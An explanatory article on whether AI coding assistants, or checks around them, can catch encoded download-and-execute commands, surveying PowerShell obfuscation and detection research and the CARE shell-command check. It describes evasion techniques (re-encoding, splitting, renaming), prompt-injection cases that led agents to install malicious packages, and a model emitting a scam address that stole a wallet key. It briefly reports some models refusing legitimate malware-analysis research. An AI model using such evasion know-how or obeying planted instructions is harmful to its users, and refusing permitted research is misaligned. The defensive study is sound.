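# Can AI assistants recognise dangerous commands before they emit them?

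## What is an encoded download-and-execute command, and why would an assistant write one?

An encoded download-and-execute command is a line that tells a computer to undo an encoding, fetch a program from the network and run it immediately. Attackers have used the pattern for years to install malicious software, because one short line can bring in a program of any size while revealing almost nothing about what the program will do. The pattern now matters for AI assistants, which are products built on large language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, because people ask them to write commands and scripts. Coding agents, which are assistants that can also act on a computer, run the commands they write. An assistant that emits such a line can infect its user's computer. It is still an open question whether the assistant, or some check around it, can recognise the line in time.

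A shell command is a line of text that tells an operating system to run programs. The shell is the program that reads the line and carries it out, such as Bash on Linux or PowerShell on Windows. Typing `ls` in Bash lists the files in a folder, and an equally short command can delete the folder. Users can also fit several steps on one line by making the output of one program the input of the next.

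A language model produces only text, so a coding agent needs other software to run its commands. The model writes a structured request that names a tool (here, the shell) and gives the command as a string. The software starts a shell, passes it the string, and adds whatever the command prints to the model's input. The model then writes its next step. In a plain chat, a person copies the command into a terminal window instead. In both cases, the command exists as text before it runs.

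### Encoding, encryption and obfuscation

Encoding means rewriting data in a different set of characters, using a public rule that anyone can reverse. The most common encoding in commands is base64, which engineers designed to carry arbitrary data through systems that accept only plain characters.

Base64 turns the word "foo", a common placeholder in programming, into "Zm9v". A computer stores each letter as eight bits: f is 01100110 and o is 01101111. Base64 joins the three letters into 24 bits and splits them into four groups of six: 011001, 100110, 111101 and 101111. As numbers, these are 25, 38, 61 and 47. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) contains the standard's full table of 64 characters, which matches these numbers to Z, m, 9 and v. Anyone with the same table can turn "Zm9v" back into "foo".

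Unlike encrypted text, Base64 text can be decoded without a secret key. Josefsson warns that Base64 hides things like passwords from view but provides no "computational confidentiality", and mentions users who have posted a record of a network exchange without realising that the odd-looking string in it was their password.

Obfuscation, a broader term than encoding, is any change that makes code harder to read or match without changing what it does, such as giving variables meaningless names or splitting up a word that would reveal the code's purpose. Base64 is one simple method. The difference between base64 and heavier obfuscation matters to anyone building a check, because a program can undo base64 in one mechanical step, but there may be no single rule for restoring a heavily obfuscated script.

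### Decode, fetch, run

An encoded download-and-execute command begins with a block of letters and digits and an instruction to decode it. This decodes to a second command, which downloads a program from a network address. The computer then runs the program, often before anyone has looked at it. *Flowsh* (2026), which presents a shell designed for AI agents, notes that a script downloaded and run in this way can modify files and send further network requests. *SCORE* (2024), a paper on detecting malicious scripts, describes a real malicious script that downloaded programs from a remote server and ran them without verifying them.

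A person reading the original line therefore faces two obstacles. The first is that the address is hidden, although the encoding is easy to reverse. The second is that the line doesn't contain the program that will do the damage.

Every stage of such a command also has routine administrative uses, so a simple text search can't establish that the command is malicious. PowerShell has a built-in option that accepts a whole command in base64 and runs it. Microsoft's *about PowerShell exe* recommends the option for commands with complex quotation marks or curly braces, which tend to break when one program passes them to another, and gives an example that lists a folder. Microsoft's blog post *PowerShell –EncodedCommand and Round-Trips* calls the option "a great feature" for the same reason. The option expects a character format that uses two bytes for each ordinary letter, so "foo" is encoded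 as "ZgBvAG8A", and a check must account for this format to decode such commands correctly.

Downloading and running code is just as common. The makers of the Rust programming language recommend installing it with a one-line command that downloads a script and passes it straight to the shell. Package managers, which programmers use to add other people's code to their own, do something similar less visibly. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) explains that npm, the package manager for JavaScript, automatically runs any installation scripts that a package declares, with the user's full privileges. Only 2.2% of packages declare such scripts, but anyone who installs an average package implicitly trusts 79 packages by other people, so a harmful script in one package can reach users of many others.

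Cloud servers routinely decode a script, run it and fetch software from the network. A customer who starts a virtual server at Amazon can attach a set-up script to it. According to AWS's *Run commands when you launch an EC2 instance with user data input*, the script must be in base64, and it runs at first launch as root, the account with unlimited rights. Its example script updates the system and installs a web server from the network. Other set-up tools support parts of this sequence. cloud-init's *User-data formats* describes a file containing only a list of web addresses. The tool reads the contents of each address and treats them as further set-up instructions, which can include scripts. cloudbase-init accepts base64 content in its set-up files and writes the decoded version to disk.

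Rules that detect encoded PowerShell commands can also flag legitimate ones. Splunk's *Malicious PowerShell Process*, a published detection rule, includes a notice to expect false positives from legitimate scripts, system administrators and applications. Babinski (2022), in *PowerShell -encodedcommand Switch*, rates a match as high severity but lists Windows Config Manager, a standard administration tool, as a known false positive. The form of the command is therefore only a reason to look closer. The Amazon script differs from an attack in who wrote it, who controls the download address and whether the machine's owner wanted it to run.

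### How an assistant comes to emit one

The simplest reason an assistant writes a download-and-execute command is that a user asks for one. A user who wants to install Rust should get the official one-line installer. Another user may want an attack tool, or may be following instructions from a scammer's web page. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports how seven AI applications responded when told to download and run a remote script. Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Continue refused. Cursor and Cline ran it on explicit instruction, though they rejected addresses with suspicious names such as attacker.com. Langflow tried but reported that it could not. Neither policy looks satisfactory, because an application that refuses all remote scripts will also refuse Rust's installer, and a filter on suspicious names won't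 stop an attacker who uses an ordinary one.

The request can also come from somebody other than the user. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in the files, web pages or messages an agent reads in order to redirect it. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that a coding agent on a customer's machine had tried to install a known malicious npm package because of an unexplained instruction file in the Downloads folder. The firm stopped the installation before any code ran. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, notes that the firm sells monitoring for AI agents, and nobody has independently checked its figures.

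Finally, a model can repeat something harmful from its training data, with no attacker in the conversation. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case in November 2024, when a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token on a particular trading platform. The platform had no official programming interface for trading, and scammers had spread documentation for a fake one across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites. ChatGPT's script sent the private key of the user's wallet to the scammers, and the user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it.

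To find out whether this was a fluke, the researchers took two databases of known scam addresses and kept the 28,570 pages they could still open. A language model read the text of each page and wrote short programming requests that the page might seem to answer. Four production models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) then wrote code for more than 265,000 of these requests, and three malicious-address detectors checked every web address in the code. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained an address that at least one detector flagged. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which models wrote the requests and the code.

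The 4.24% figure does not measure the risk in everyday programming, because the researchers told the request-writing model to aim each request at one specific scam page. The collection therefore leans towards subjects where scams are common. Of the 3,150 requests that led all four models to produce a malicious address, 1,991 already contained the name or address of a known scam site.

Chen and colleagues also built a hard test set from the requests on which all four models had failed. Three annotators removed anything that was not a plausible developer's request, which left 1,377. Seven models released in 2025 included malicious addresses in their answers to between 12.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 47.3% (DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1) of these requests. The researchers call this a stress test and warn against treating the results as natural rates. Gemini's rate was low largely because it declined 40% of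 the requests. Of the programs it did complete, 22.3% were malicious, close to GPT-5's 24.7%. Repeating scam sites named in the requests cannot explain the results, because only 342 requests name one. On the other 1,035, the rates calculated from the published counts range from 13.8% to 48.8%, about the same as for the whole set. General-purpose guardrails caught few or none of the malicious programs.

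The study counted scam addresses in code, not download-and-execute commands, and its models are a year or more behind those in use at the end of 2026. It is still relevant because a download-and-execute command needs an address to fetch from. A model that fills in a scammer's address from memory turns a normal installer into a malicious one, even if neither the user nor the model intended harm.

### How to score a check

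A check on commands can miss a dangerous command or flag a harmless one, and a single accuracy figure does not show which error the check is making. The table uses invented counts for 1,000 commands.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless commands | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All commands | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of dangerous commands that the check flags (18 of 20, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless commands that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged commands that are dangerous (18 of 67, or about 27%), so nearly three in four warnings a developer sees from this check are for harmless commands. Precision is low despite the high detection rate and low false-positive rate because the base rate, the share of all commands that are dangerous before any check, is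 only 2% here.

*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) describes a search of npm installation scripts for keywords, such as the names of common download commands, drawn from 485 known malicious packages. The search flagged 74 packages, of which 11 were malicious, a precision of about 15%. The detection rate is unknown because nobody counted the malicious packages whose scripts contained none of the keywords. Security work often has this gap, since the threats a check misses are harder to count than the items it flags.

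### Where a check can sit

When a harmful program runs during installation, as in the attacks that *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested on coding agents, a warning after installation comes too late to stop it from running. That leaves four places for a check.

- In training. Developers can clean the data that a model learns from, or train the model to decline, so that it never writes the command. Chen and colleagues suggest removing training data that contains scam addresses, and weakening the associations a trained model has already formed between innocent tasks and those addresses.
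- In the model's own review, or self-check. The assistant judges the command it has written or is about to run. It has the whole conversation to go on, including what the user asked for. But if a planted instruction has redirected the model, that instruction is in the conversation as well.
- Between output and execution. A separate program or model, an output-side classifier, judges the command while it is still text. It can be as simple as a list of forbidden patterns or as elaborate as a second language model, and it can decode base64 before it decides. For scam addresses, Chen and colleagues want a lookup of every address in the generated code before the user sees it, and they knew of no production model that had one.
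- At run time. The surrounding system watches or restricts what the command does once it has started. *Flowsh* sends every network request through a proxy, a relay that sits outside the agent's sandbox (an enforced limit on what a process can reach), and the proxy forwards a request only if the policy allows it. By that point base64 no longer hides the address, because the computer has had to decode it in order to connect.

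## What has malware detection learned about encoded scripts?

Antivirus companies were dealing with encoded commands long before AI assistants wrote any. Most published research concerns PowerShell, which comes with Windows and can access almost every part of the system with a single line of text. Defenders began by searching for known malicious text. When attackers varied the text, researchers tried measuring how odd a script looks, undoing the obfuscation, training classifiers on examples and, most recently, using language models to analyse the script.

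### Signature rules

A signature rule marks a command or file as malicious if it matches a fixed text pattern. *Revoke-Obfuscation* (Bohannon and Holmes, 2017) describes how a defender might write one for a PowerShell command that downloads code and runs it. The rule requires four pieces of text in the same script: the command that runs a string as code, the command that creates an object, the name of PowerShell's usual web client, and the beginning of a call that downloads from a web address. Harmless scripts often contain the first of these too, so the rule depends on finding all four together.

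Rules like this are fast because a computer only has to compare text, without running the script or working out what it does. They are also easy to audit. When a rule fires, an analyst can see which words matched and can note any innocent program that triggers it, as Babinski did with Windows Config Manager.

The trouble is that a rule describes how code is written, and PowerShell lets people write the same behaviour in a huge number of ways. The research describes four main families of evasion:

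- Re-encoding rewrites the script in base64 or another alphabet, so that the original words no longer appear.
- Splitting and reassembling breaks a telltale word into pieces, which the script joins up again when it runs.
- Renaming swaps a recognisable name for an abbreviation, a synonym or a random string.
- Building code at run time means that the script computes its next instructions, which therefore don't exist as text until it is already running.

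Attackers can use free tools to rewrite a script in these ways automatically. Bohannon and Holmes report that output from two such tools, including Bohannon's own Invoke-Obfuscation, had turned up in real malware. Anyone writing a detection rule has to foresee each variant, and a looser pattern that covers more of them also catches more harmless scripts.

When a script runs on Windows, an interface passes its code to the antivirus program stage by stage, including code that the script fetched or built while running. PowerShell can also log this material. According to Bohannon and Holmes, this automatically counters most of the tricks that work on the text of a script. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PowerPeeler*, point out that the interface doesn't pass on the result of every small computation, so some disguises survive. None of this helps with a command that an assistant has just written,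 because the command hasn't run yet. A check that reads the command has only the disguised text to work with, as does a scanner reading a file on disk.

### Treating the disguise as a clue

Bohannon and Holmes looked for the obfuscation itself. Obfuscation hides what a script does, but it also makes the script look strange in ways a program can measure.

Their simplest measure was letter frequency. Metasploit, a toolkit for testing network security, can produce a small download script whose variables all have random names. In a small experiment, the four most common letters made up only 24% of that script, compared with 35% or more in normal ones. A related method compares the frequencies of all the characters in a script with those in ordinary scripts. This approach missed too many obfuscated scripts, so Bohannon and Holmes moved on to syntax trees (Rusak, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2018,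 *POSTER*).

A syntax tree is built by a parser from the text of a script. Each command becomes a node, with its arguments as nodes beneath it. The tree ignores spacing and capitalisation, so tricks that rely on those don't affect it. Other tricks change the tree in obvious ways. For example, a web address written as a single string produces one text node, while the same address split into five pieces and joined produces five text nodes and several joining operations.

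From each tree, Revoke-Obfuscation calculates 4,098 features, such as the share of nodes of each type. A simple statistical model weighs the features and classifies the script as obfuscated or not. Rusak and colleagues say the classifiers performed well on test data. They also warn that hand-chosen features are vulnerable to obfuscation aimed at the tree itself, and someone had published such a method in the same year as the tool.

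When their tool flagged a script, Bohannon and Holmes wanted a second investigation into what the script was for, not an automatic block. That investigation needs the original code, which the tool doesn't recover.

### Undoing the obfuscation

Normalisation means undoing simple encodings and rewriting a command into a standard form before judging it. Base64 is easy to decode, but heavier obfuscation takes more work to undo, and researchers have tried two approaches.

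Static recovery works from the text without running the whole script. A program can recognise a known trick, such as a string in scrambled order, and reverse it with a fixed rule. It can also cut a suspicious piece out of the syntax tree and evaluate it on its own. Both methods are harder to apply when the piece depends on something elsewhere in the script, such as a variable that a loop has changed several times.

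Dynamic recovery runs the script in a controlled environment and records the decoded instructions. This works because a disguised script has to restore its own instructions before the computer can follow them.

*PowerDrive* (Ugarte, Maiorca and colleagues, 2019) combined the two. The tool first identifies how the outermost layer is disguised. It uses rules to unscramble strings. For encoded layers, it replaces PowerShell's command for running a string with a version that prints the string instead, which makes the next layer readable. It repeats this until it finds no more obfuscation, then runs the result to collect any programs that the script downloads. It also removes obstacles to analysis, such as pause instructions, which malware often uses to slow analysis down. About half of the scripts contained one.

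The researchers tested PowerDrive on malicious scripts from 2017 and 2018. Excluding scripts that didn't work at all, it analysed 4,642 and failed on 186, a success rate of about 96%. Nearly all the scripts had exactly one layer of obfuscation, which in 89% of those cases was a plain encoding. Only one script had two layers.

That may make real attacks look simpler than they are, because most of the scripts came from a collection that the security firm Palo Alto Networks had assembled for a study of encoded PowerShell commands, where plain encoding is bound to be common. The success rate is therefore a fair guide to ordinary encoded commands, but not to anything more elaborate.

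In a harder test, Li and colleagues took 100 readable scripts, half of them malicious, and obfuscated each one two or three times with methods chosen at random. They then checked by hand whether each tool had recovered the original meaning. PowerDrive got none right, largely because it joined all the lines of a script together, which produced invalid code. Two other tools that rely mainly on text patterns got two and four right. The best of the earlier tools, which works from the syntax tree and tracks variables, got 46. PowerPeeler, the researchers' own dynamic tool, got 95.

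PowerPeeler is a modified version of PowerShell. It parses a script into a syntax tree and links each relevant part of the tree to the low-level instruction that will carry it out. As the script runs, the tool records the result of each of these instructions, then replaces the code that produced the result with the result itself. If a script assembles a web address from six fragments inside a loop, the recovered version contains the whole address.

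PowerPeeler exposed many hidden web addresses in short malicious commands. Li and colleagues collected 381 distinct malicious samples that used PowerShell's command line. A pattern search found 17 web addresses in the original text and 285 after PowerPeeler had processed the samples. Much of that gain came from decoding base64. A much simpler tool, which has a special step for PowerShell's encoded-command option, brought the number to 211.

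Recovery can also make a signature rule work again after obfuscation has defeated it. The researchers made ten obfuscated versions of a well-known script that switches off Windows's malware scanning. Microsoft Defender recognised the original script by features such as a particular word. It let all ten obfuscated versions run in ordinary PowerShell, but blocked them all when PowerPeeler passed it the recovered text during the run. The test was small, with only one original script, but it shows that Defender's rule was good enough and failed because the word it matched was not in the obfuscated text.

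Dynamic recovery has drawbacks as a way to check an assistant's commands. It runs untrusted code, so it needs a well-sealed environment. It can only recover the parts of a script that actually run, which is why adding a static tool raised the number of recovered addresses in one comparison from 2,400 to 3,050. It cannot help if the script needs a key from outside. At the average speed that Li and colleagues measured for short commands, a typical sample takes about 13 seconds. A developer would notice that delay on every command unless the check used dynamic recovery only for the few that simple decoding can't handle.

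### Classifiers that learn from examples

Researchers can train a program on thousands of labelled commands so that it learns which patterns matter, instead of writing rules themselves. Hendler, Kels and Rubin (2018) did this with data from Microsoft in *Detecting Malicious PowerShell Commands using Deep Neural Networks*. Their 60,098 harmless commands came from the company's own network. They obtained 5,819 malicious commands by running known malware in a sandbox. Microsoft's security experts contributed another 471 malicious commands, which the researchers kept for the final test.

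Before training, the researchers decoded every command that used the encoded-command option, because encoded commands gave a detector "no useful detection data". They also replaced digits with asterisks and removed near-duplicates, so that a detector couldn't score well by memorising commands it had already seen.

The researchers compared several detector designs. The simplest counted words or three-character sequences. A convolutional network slides small filters along the command, each responding to a short pattern of characters. A recurrent network reads the characters in order and carries information forward. The researchers set each detector's threshold to allow a fixed false-positive rate, then measured how many malicious commands it caught.

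| Detector | 1 false alarm in 1,000: familiar malware | 1 in 1,000: new malware | 1 in 10,000: familiar malware | 1 in 10,000: new malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-character sequences | 98% | 83% | 95% | 66% |
| Word counts | 93% | 50% | 87% | 35% |
| Convolutional network, 4 layers | 96% | 76% | 89% | 65% |
| Convolutional network, 9 layers | 89% | 52% | 73% | 24% |
| Recurrent network | 95% | 81% | 85% | 64% |

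"Familiar" malware means commands that the detector had not seen but that came from the same sandbox runs as its training data. The new malware came from the security experts, and every detector did worse on it. Detectors based on word counts lost almost half of their detections at the looser setting, and the most elaborate network did worst of all at the stricter setting. A trained classifier's detection rate therefore depends partly on where the test examples came from.

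Combining the three-character detector with the smaller convolutional network raised detection of the new malware to 89% at one false alarm in 1,000, and to 72% at one in 10,000. The two made different mistakes, and the combination caught 42 commands that the three-character detector had missed. Of these, 15 contained names in which letters alternated with digits. Most of these names looked like web addresses that malware had generated at random. Each name appeared only once, so counting sequences was useless, but a filter in the network could learn the pattern "digit, anything, digit".

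The false-alarm figures are less reliable. The test contained about 12,000 harmless commands, so a rate of one in 10,000 corresponds to a single false alarm. All of the harmless commands came from one company during one month, and another company's administrators may write quite different ones. About 8% of the malicious commands came from Kovter, a family of malware that stores its script elsewhere on the machine and runs a very short command pointing to it. The command itself contains nothing visibly harmful, so a classifier can only learn that commands of that shape tend to be malicious.

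Rusak and colleagues thought that character patterns missed too much of a program's structure, and proposed giving neural networks the syntax tree. In their first experiment, they used only two features, the depth of the tree and the number of nodes, and sorted malicious scripts into eight families with 85% accuracy. That is a good result for two features, but every script was malicious, so they left for later work the question of whether the method can tell malicious scripts from harmless ones.

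In a later study, *Detecting PowerShell-based Fileless Cryptojacking Attacks Using Machine Learning*, Varlioglu, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) list the 85% in a table of detection rates for malicious scripts, although it isn't a detection rate. For their own experiment, which did compare malicious scripts with harmless ones, they trained CodeBERT, a language model for program code that is small by current standards, on equal numbers of both. It caught 96.6% of the malicious scripts with syntax trees as input and 93.6% without them.

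This appears to favour trees modestly, but the published numbers are slightly inconsistent. The paper gives both versions the same precision, 96.1%, and the same F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, of 96.3%. With that precision, a detection rate of 93.6% would normally give an F1 of about 94.8%. The benefit of the trees may therefore be smaller than it appears, or the result of an error in the table. The researchers also omitted deobfuscation to save computing time, which affects what their model may have learned.

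### Language models as script analysts

Unlike these classifiers, a large language model can explain in ordinary words what a script does. Whether the explanation is right depends partly on whether the model can decipher the obfuscated code.

A late-2023 version of GPT-4 correctly recovered 17 of the 100 scripts in the test used for PowerPeeler. Li and colleagues found that it handled light disguises well, such as odd capital letters and abbreviated names, but struggled with several layers of disguise. It also shortened long strings despite instructions not to, and could give different answers to the same prompt. It did much better on the short command-line samples. Its output for those contained 228 web addresses, compared with PowerPeeler's 285, although the count doesn't show how many of the addresses were real.

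That last problem led later researchers to score models on whether they recovered the correct hidden address. In 2024, Patsakis and colleagues gave language models PowerShell scripts from a campaign by Emotet, a malware family whose scripts download further programs. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model recovered 69.6% of the full web addresses and 88.8% of the domain names. A model can get the domain name right and the rest of the address wrong, but the domain may be enough to block a known bad site.

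One campaign tends to use one style of disguise, so Kim and colleagues built a broader test. They collected 634 malicious scripts in PowerShell, JavaScript and VBScript, and two experts worked out by hand every address, domain and file location that a reader could recover without running the script. They then sorted these items by difficulty. Some were in plain text, others needed one or more standard steps, such as joining strings or decoding base64, and the hardest required following logic specific to the script.

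Ten models took the test. The table shows the share of items that the two strongest recovered.

| How the script stores the item | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| In plain text | 91.7% | 89.4% |
| One step of rejoining text | 90.9% | 88.3% |
| One decoding step | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Two standard steps | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Three or more standard steps | 19.0% | 23.8% |
| Behind logic particular to the script | 35.4% | 46.1% |

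The models did fairly well with one layer of encoding, but their performance dropped quickly with more layers. The row for three or more steps is based on only 21 items. The models also reported many wrong items, and about a third of GPT-5.6 Terra's answers did not match the experts' list. Its overall F1 score was 65.4, compared with 22.4 for the best tool that searches for fixed patterns. Google and OpenAI have both since released stronger models, which may well score higher.

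Engineers can fix the middle of that table without a better model. Kim and colleagues used an ordinary program to undo the standard steps when they sorted the items, and a check could do the same before showing a script to a model. In their recent PowerShell samples, 65% of the web addresses were in plain text, another 13% needed only standard steps, and the remaining 22% needed real analysis. Small models had often filled gaps by repeating example addresses from the prompt. When the researchers gave one small model extra training on the task and simple tools for manipulating strings, its precision rose from 31% to 48%.

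Models were also more likely to give an incomplete answer, or none, when scripts were long, and the recent JavaScript samples averaged more than 300,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Shell commands are usually far shorter, so length matters less for an assistant's one-line output than for a script that it downloads. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 refused to analyse the samples, and the researchers left them out of the comparison. A check built on a cautious model can treat a refusal as an alarm only if the model doesn't also refuse harmless scripts.

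Finding a hidden address in a known malicious script is a different task from deciding whether a script is malicious. *Detection and Explanation of PowerShell Malware with Large Language Models* (Wang, Topolovec and colleagues, 2026) tested the second task. The study gave five downloadable models 196 malicious and 200 harmless PowerShell scripts, with the comments removed so that they couldn't reveal the answer.

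Llama 3.3 had the highest accuracy, at 91.7%. The rates of false alarms and missed malicious scripts varied much more than accuracy. Mixtral flagged only 1.5% of the harmless scripts but missed 14.3% of the malicious ones. Gemma 3 missed 2.6% of the malicious scripts but flagged 28.1% of the harmless ones, far too many for a developer to tolerate. Although none of the models had been trained for this task, four of the five scored higher than the best specialised detector in the comparison, which reached 87.7%.

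The researchers then tested whether the models' correct verdicts were based on the malicious code. They asked each model to identify the lines that made a script malicious, deleted those lines, and sent the rest to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with more than 70 security products. Before the deletions, an average of 40.3% of the products flagged each malicious script. Afterwards, that share was 23.3 to 27.6 percentage points lower, depending on the model. Deleting the lines that Llama 3.3 identified lowered it by 26.2 points, even though they made up only 14.7% of the lines.

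This is decent evidence that the models pointed to lines that security products also react to. It is less certain that those lines did the harm. Many products use signature rules, and deleting a telltale word will stop a rule from matching even if the word had no effect on what the script did. The study doesn't report a baseline in which the same number of lines are deleted at random. The deletions also usually left something that at least one product flagged. Even with the most thorough model, only 26.2% of the malicious scripts ended up with no product flagging them.

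The accuracy figures also call for caution because all of the scripts came from public GitHub repositories, so the models may have seen some of them during training. Although the dataset contained some obfuscated scripts, Wang and colleagues left a proper study of deliberate obfuscation to future work. They therefore mostly measured how well a model judges code it can read, while Kim and colleagues measured how much it can read. Checking encoded commands requires both abilities, and neither study measured them together.

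### Is it obfuscated, or is it malicious?

Many of these detectors don't clearly separate whether code is disguised from whether it does something the machine's owner would not want. People use the first question as a stand-in for the second because a program can answer it from the text alone, and the two answers often agree. Li and colleagues write that almost all malicious PowerShell scripts are now obfuscated.

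Even if that is true, most obfuscated scripts could still be harmless. Hendler and colleagues found the encoded-command option in 1,655 of their harmless commands, and a rule that treated the option as proof of an attack would have flagged them all. The problem would be worse on a normal machine, where harmless commands vastly outnumber malicious ones. Their combined detector, which judged the decoded text, raised seven false alarms on the test data when set to a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. Only two of the seven involved any encoding or obfuscation. The other five were plain commands with two or more options that malware also tends to use.

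A detector can also make the opposite mistake and pass code because it looks normal. About 5% (238) of the malicious scripts that Ugarte and colleagues analysed had no obfuscation. The proportion could be much higher among commands that an assistant writes. In the wallet theft that Chen and colleagues describe, there was no reason for ChatGPT's code to disguise the scammers' address, so an obfuscation detector would have found nothing.

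A trained classifier can make the same substitution without its designers noticing. Varlioglu and colleagues found that their malicious scripts looked more random than their harmless ones, mainly because of obfuscation and encoding. They then trained their models on the unaltered scripts. A model can do well on such data by learning to recognise obfuscation, and a test set from the same source won't reveal this. To find out, a researcher would need two more groups of scripts: obfuscated harmless ones and malicious ones in plain text. The first group is not hard to make, since Li and colleagues obfuscated 50 harmless scripts for their recovery test. The second might include scripts like the four that all of Wang and colleagues' models missed. Some of these collected information about users and network settings, while others changed the dates on files or took screenshots. An administrator might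 have good reasons to do any of these things, and relatively few security products had flagged the scripts either.

It is better to treat obfuscation as Bohannon and Holmes intended, as a reason to look further. For an assistant's command, the first step would be to decode whatever a standard decoder can handle and judge the result. If the decoded command lists a folder, it is no more suspicious than the same command in plain text. If part of the command stays unreadable, that alone justifies a warning, because a user who asked for a routine task can reasonably expect readable code.

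Even complete recovery may not settle the second question. The PowerDrive researchers extracted the download addresses from their malicious scripts and found 18 that still worked in February 2019. They listed the five whose files had drawn the most detections on VirusTotal. Of 68 products, 46 recognised the first file as malware, but only 3 of 69 recognised the fifth. Kim and colleagues found that recent PowerShell malware often keeps its files on GitHub, Dropbox or Telegram, which developers use every day. Even a perfectly decoded command may therefore look like an ordinary download from a familiar site.

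## Can a separate check on the output flag the command before it runs?

A check between a coding agent and the shell has to be fast, because an agent may issue many commands during one task. The check often has little information beyond the command itself.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built and tested *CARE*, a check of this kind for Linux shell commands. Most of CARE is ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input. It consults a language model only when its rules leave a command in doubt. CARE receives a few facts about the machine, such as which folder the agent is working in, but not the user's request or the rest of the conversation, so it can't tell whether the user wanted the command. On the other hand, an instruction planted in a web page can reach CARE only through the text of the command, even if it has already redirected the agent.

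### How CARE scores a command

CARE first normalises the command. It removes wrappers, such as an instruction to start a second shell to run the rest of the line, cleans up quotation marks and escape characters, decodes base64 and rejoins words that the command has split across variables. It does this in one pass, without running anything, and keeps the original text so that later steps can examine both versions. The decoding is deliberately light, so CARE recovers less than PowerPeeler, but its fixed rules take only about a third of a millisecond from start to finish.

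Next, a parser turns the normalised command into a syntax tree. If the parser fails and the text contains a high-risk word, CARE denies the command, so an attacker gains little by confusing the parser. Otherwise, CARE gives the command four scores between 0 and 1:

- Structure measures how the parts of the command fit together. Passing one program's output straight to a shell scores 1.00, while an ordinary link between two programs scores 0.05.
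- Meaning depends on the command's name and options. CARE has a list of about 250 names, sorted into classes. Reading a file scores 0, fetching something from the network 0.40, handing code to a shell 0.60 and destroying data 1.00. Risky options raise the score.
- Paths measures which files the command touches. Reading an ordinary system file scores 0.10 and writing to it 0.70. Any access to private keys or stored credentials scores at least 0.85.
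- Patterns comes from 139 signature rules, 32 of which concern download-and-execute commands. The score is the rule's confidence multiplied by a weight for its source. Rules from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, get full weight, and the researchers' own 16 rules get 0.60.

CARE combines these into a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

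The check allows a command that scores below 0.15, denies one that scores 0.35 or more, and treats anything in between as borderline. For example, a harmless command in the paper that copies a folder to another server scores 0.40 for meaning, because it uses the network, and 0.75 for matching a rule about transfers between machines. Each score is multiplied by 0.3, so the total is 0.12 + 0.225 = 0.345, just below the threshold for denial.

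The same arithmetic applies to a command that downloads a script and passes it straight to a shell. The network fetch contributes at least 0.12 and the structure contributes 0.10, so the total is at least 0.22, which makes the command borderline even if it matches no rule. A match with a MITRE rule at a confidence of 0.5 would add 0.15, enough to change the verdict to a denial. Rust's official installer has this form, and none of the four scores depends on who controls the download address.

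CARE first checks a borderline command for any single piece of evidence strong enough to justify a denial, such as a write to a protected system file. If it finds none, it passes the command to an LLM judge, the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, along with the command's score and a list of the rules it matched. The judge outputs one word. Its prompt instructs it to answer "dangerous" when in doubt, and "safe" only if the command has none of several features, including a "remote execution chain". A judge that followed this prompt would probably reject Rust's installer as well.

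Liu and colleagues also tested CARE without the judge. That version blocks every borderline command, so adding the judge can only release commands that CARE would otherwise block. The judge can't catch an attack that the fixed rules have already allowed.

### The main test

The main test had 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. Most of the dangerous commands came from Atomic Red Team, a public library of short commands that imitate known attacks, and from RedCode-Exec, a set of risky tasks for coding agents. The researchers added 12 well-known attacks. Nearly all the safe commands came from NL2Bash, a public collection of shell commands with English descriptions. The researchers kept commands built from the same template together in either the tuning data or the test, so that CARE's developers couldn't tune it on near-copies of the test commands.

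| Check | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Average time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 17.27% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| LLM judge on every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.55% | 1.22% | 50.23 ms |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 30.00% | 1.82% | 459.89 ms |
| CARE without the judge | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

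Granite Guardian, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard are language models from IBM, Meta and OpenAI that label text as safe or unsafe. Developers mostly use them to screen conversations for subjects such as violence or self-harm. Liu and colleagues ran them with their makers' standard prompts and no instructions about shell commands, so the results indicate what to expect when a developer adds one of these models unchanged. Granite Guardian caught more of the dangerous commands than any other check, but it also flagged almost half of the safe ones. The other two rarely flagged safe commands but missed most of the dangerous ones.

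The simple rules are a weak baseline because there were only 22 of them. A more developed rule-based system in the same test detected 57.27% of the dangerous commands, with a false-positive rate of 0.30%. CARE's detection rate fell to 60.91% without its signature rules and to 42.27% without its score for meaning. Information about what each program does and which options make it risky therefore contributed more to detection than matching the text of known attacks.

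In total, CARE blocked 167 of the 220 dangerous commands. The judge reviewed only 23 borderline commands and released three, all harmless file copies between servers. This cut false alarms from six to three, a difference that could be due to chance.

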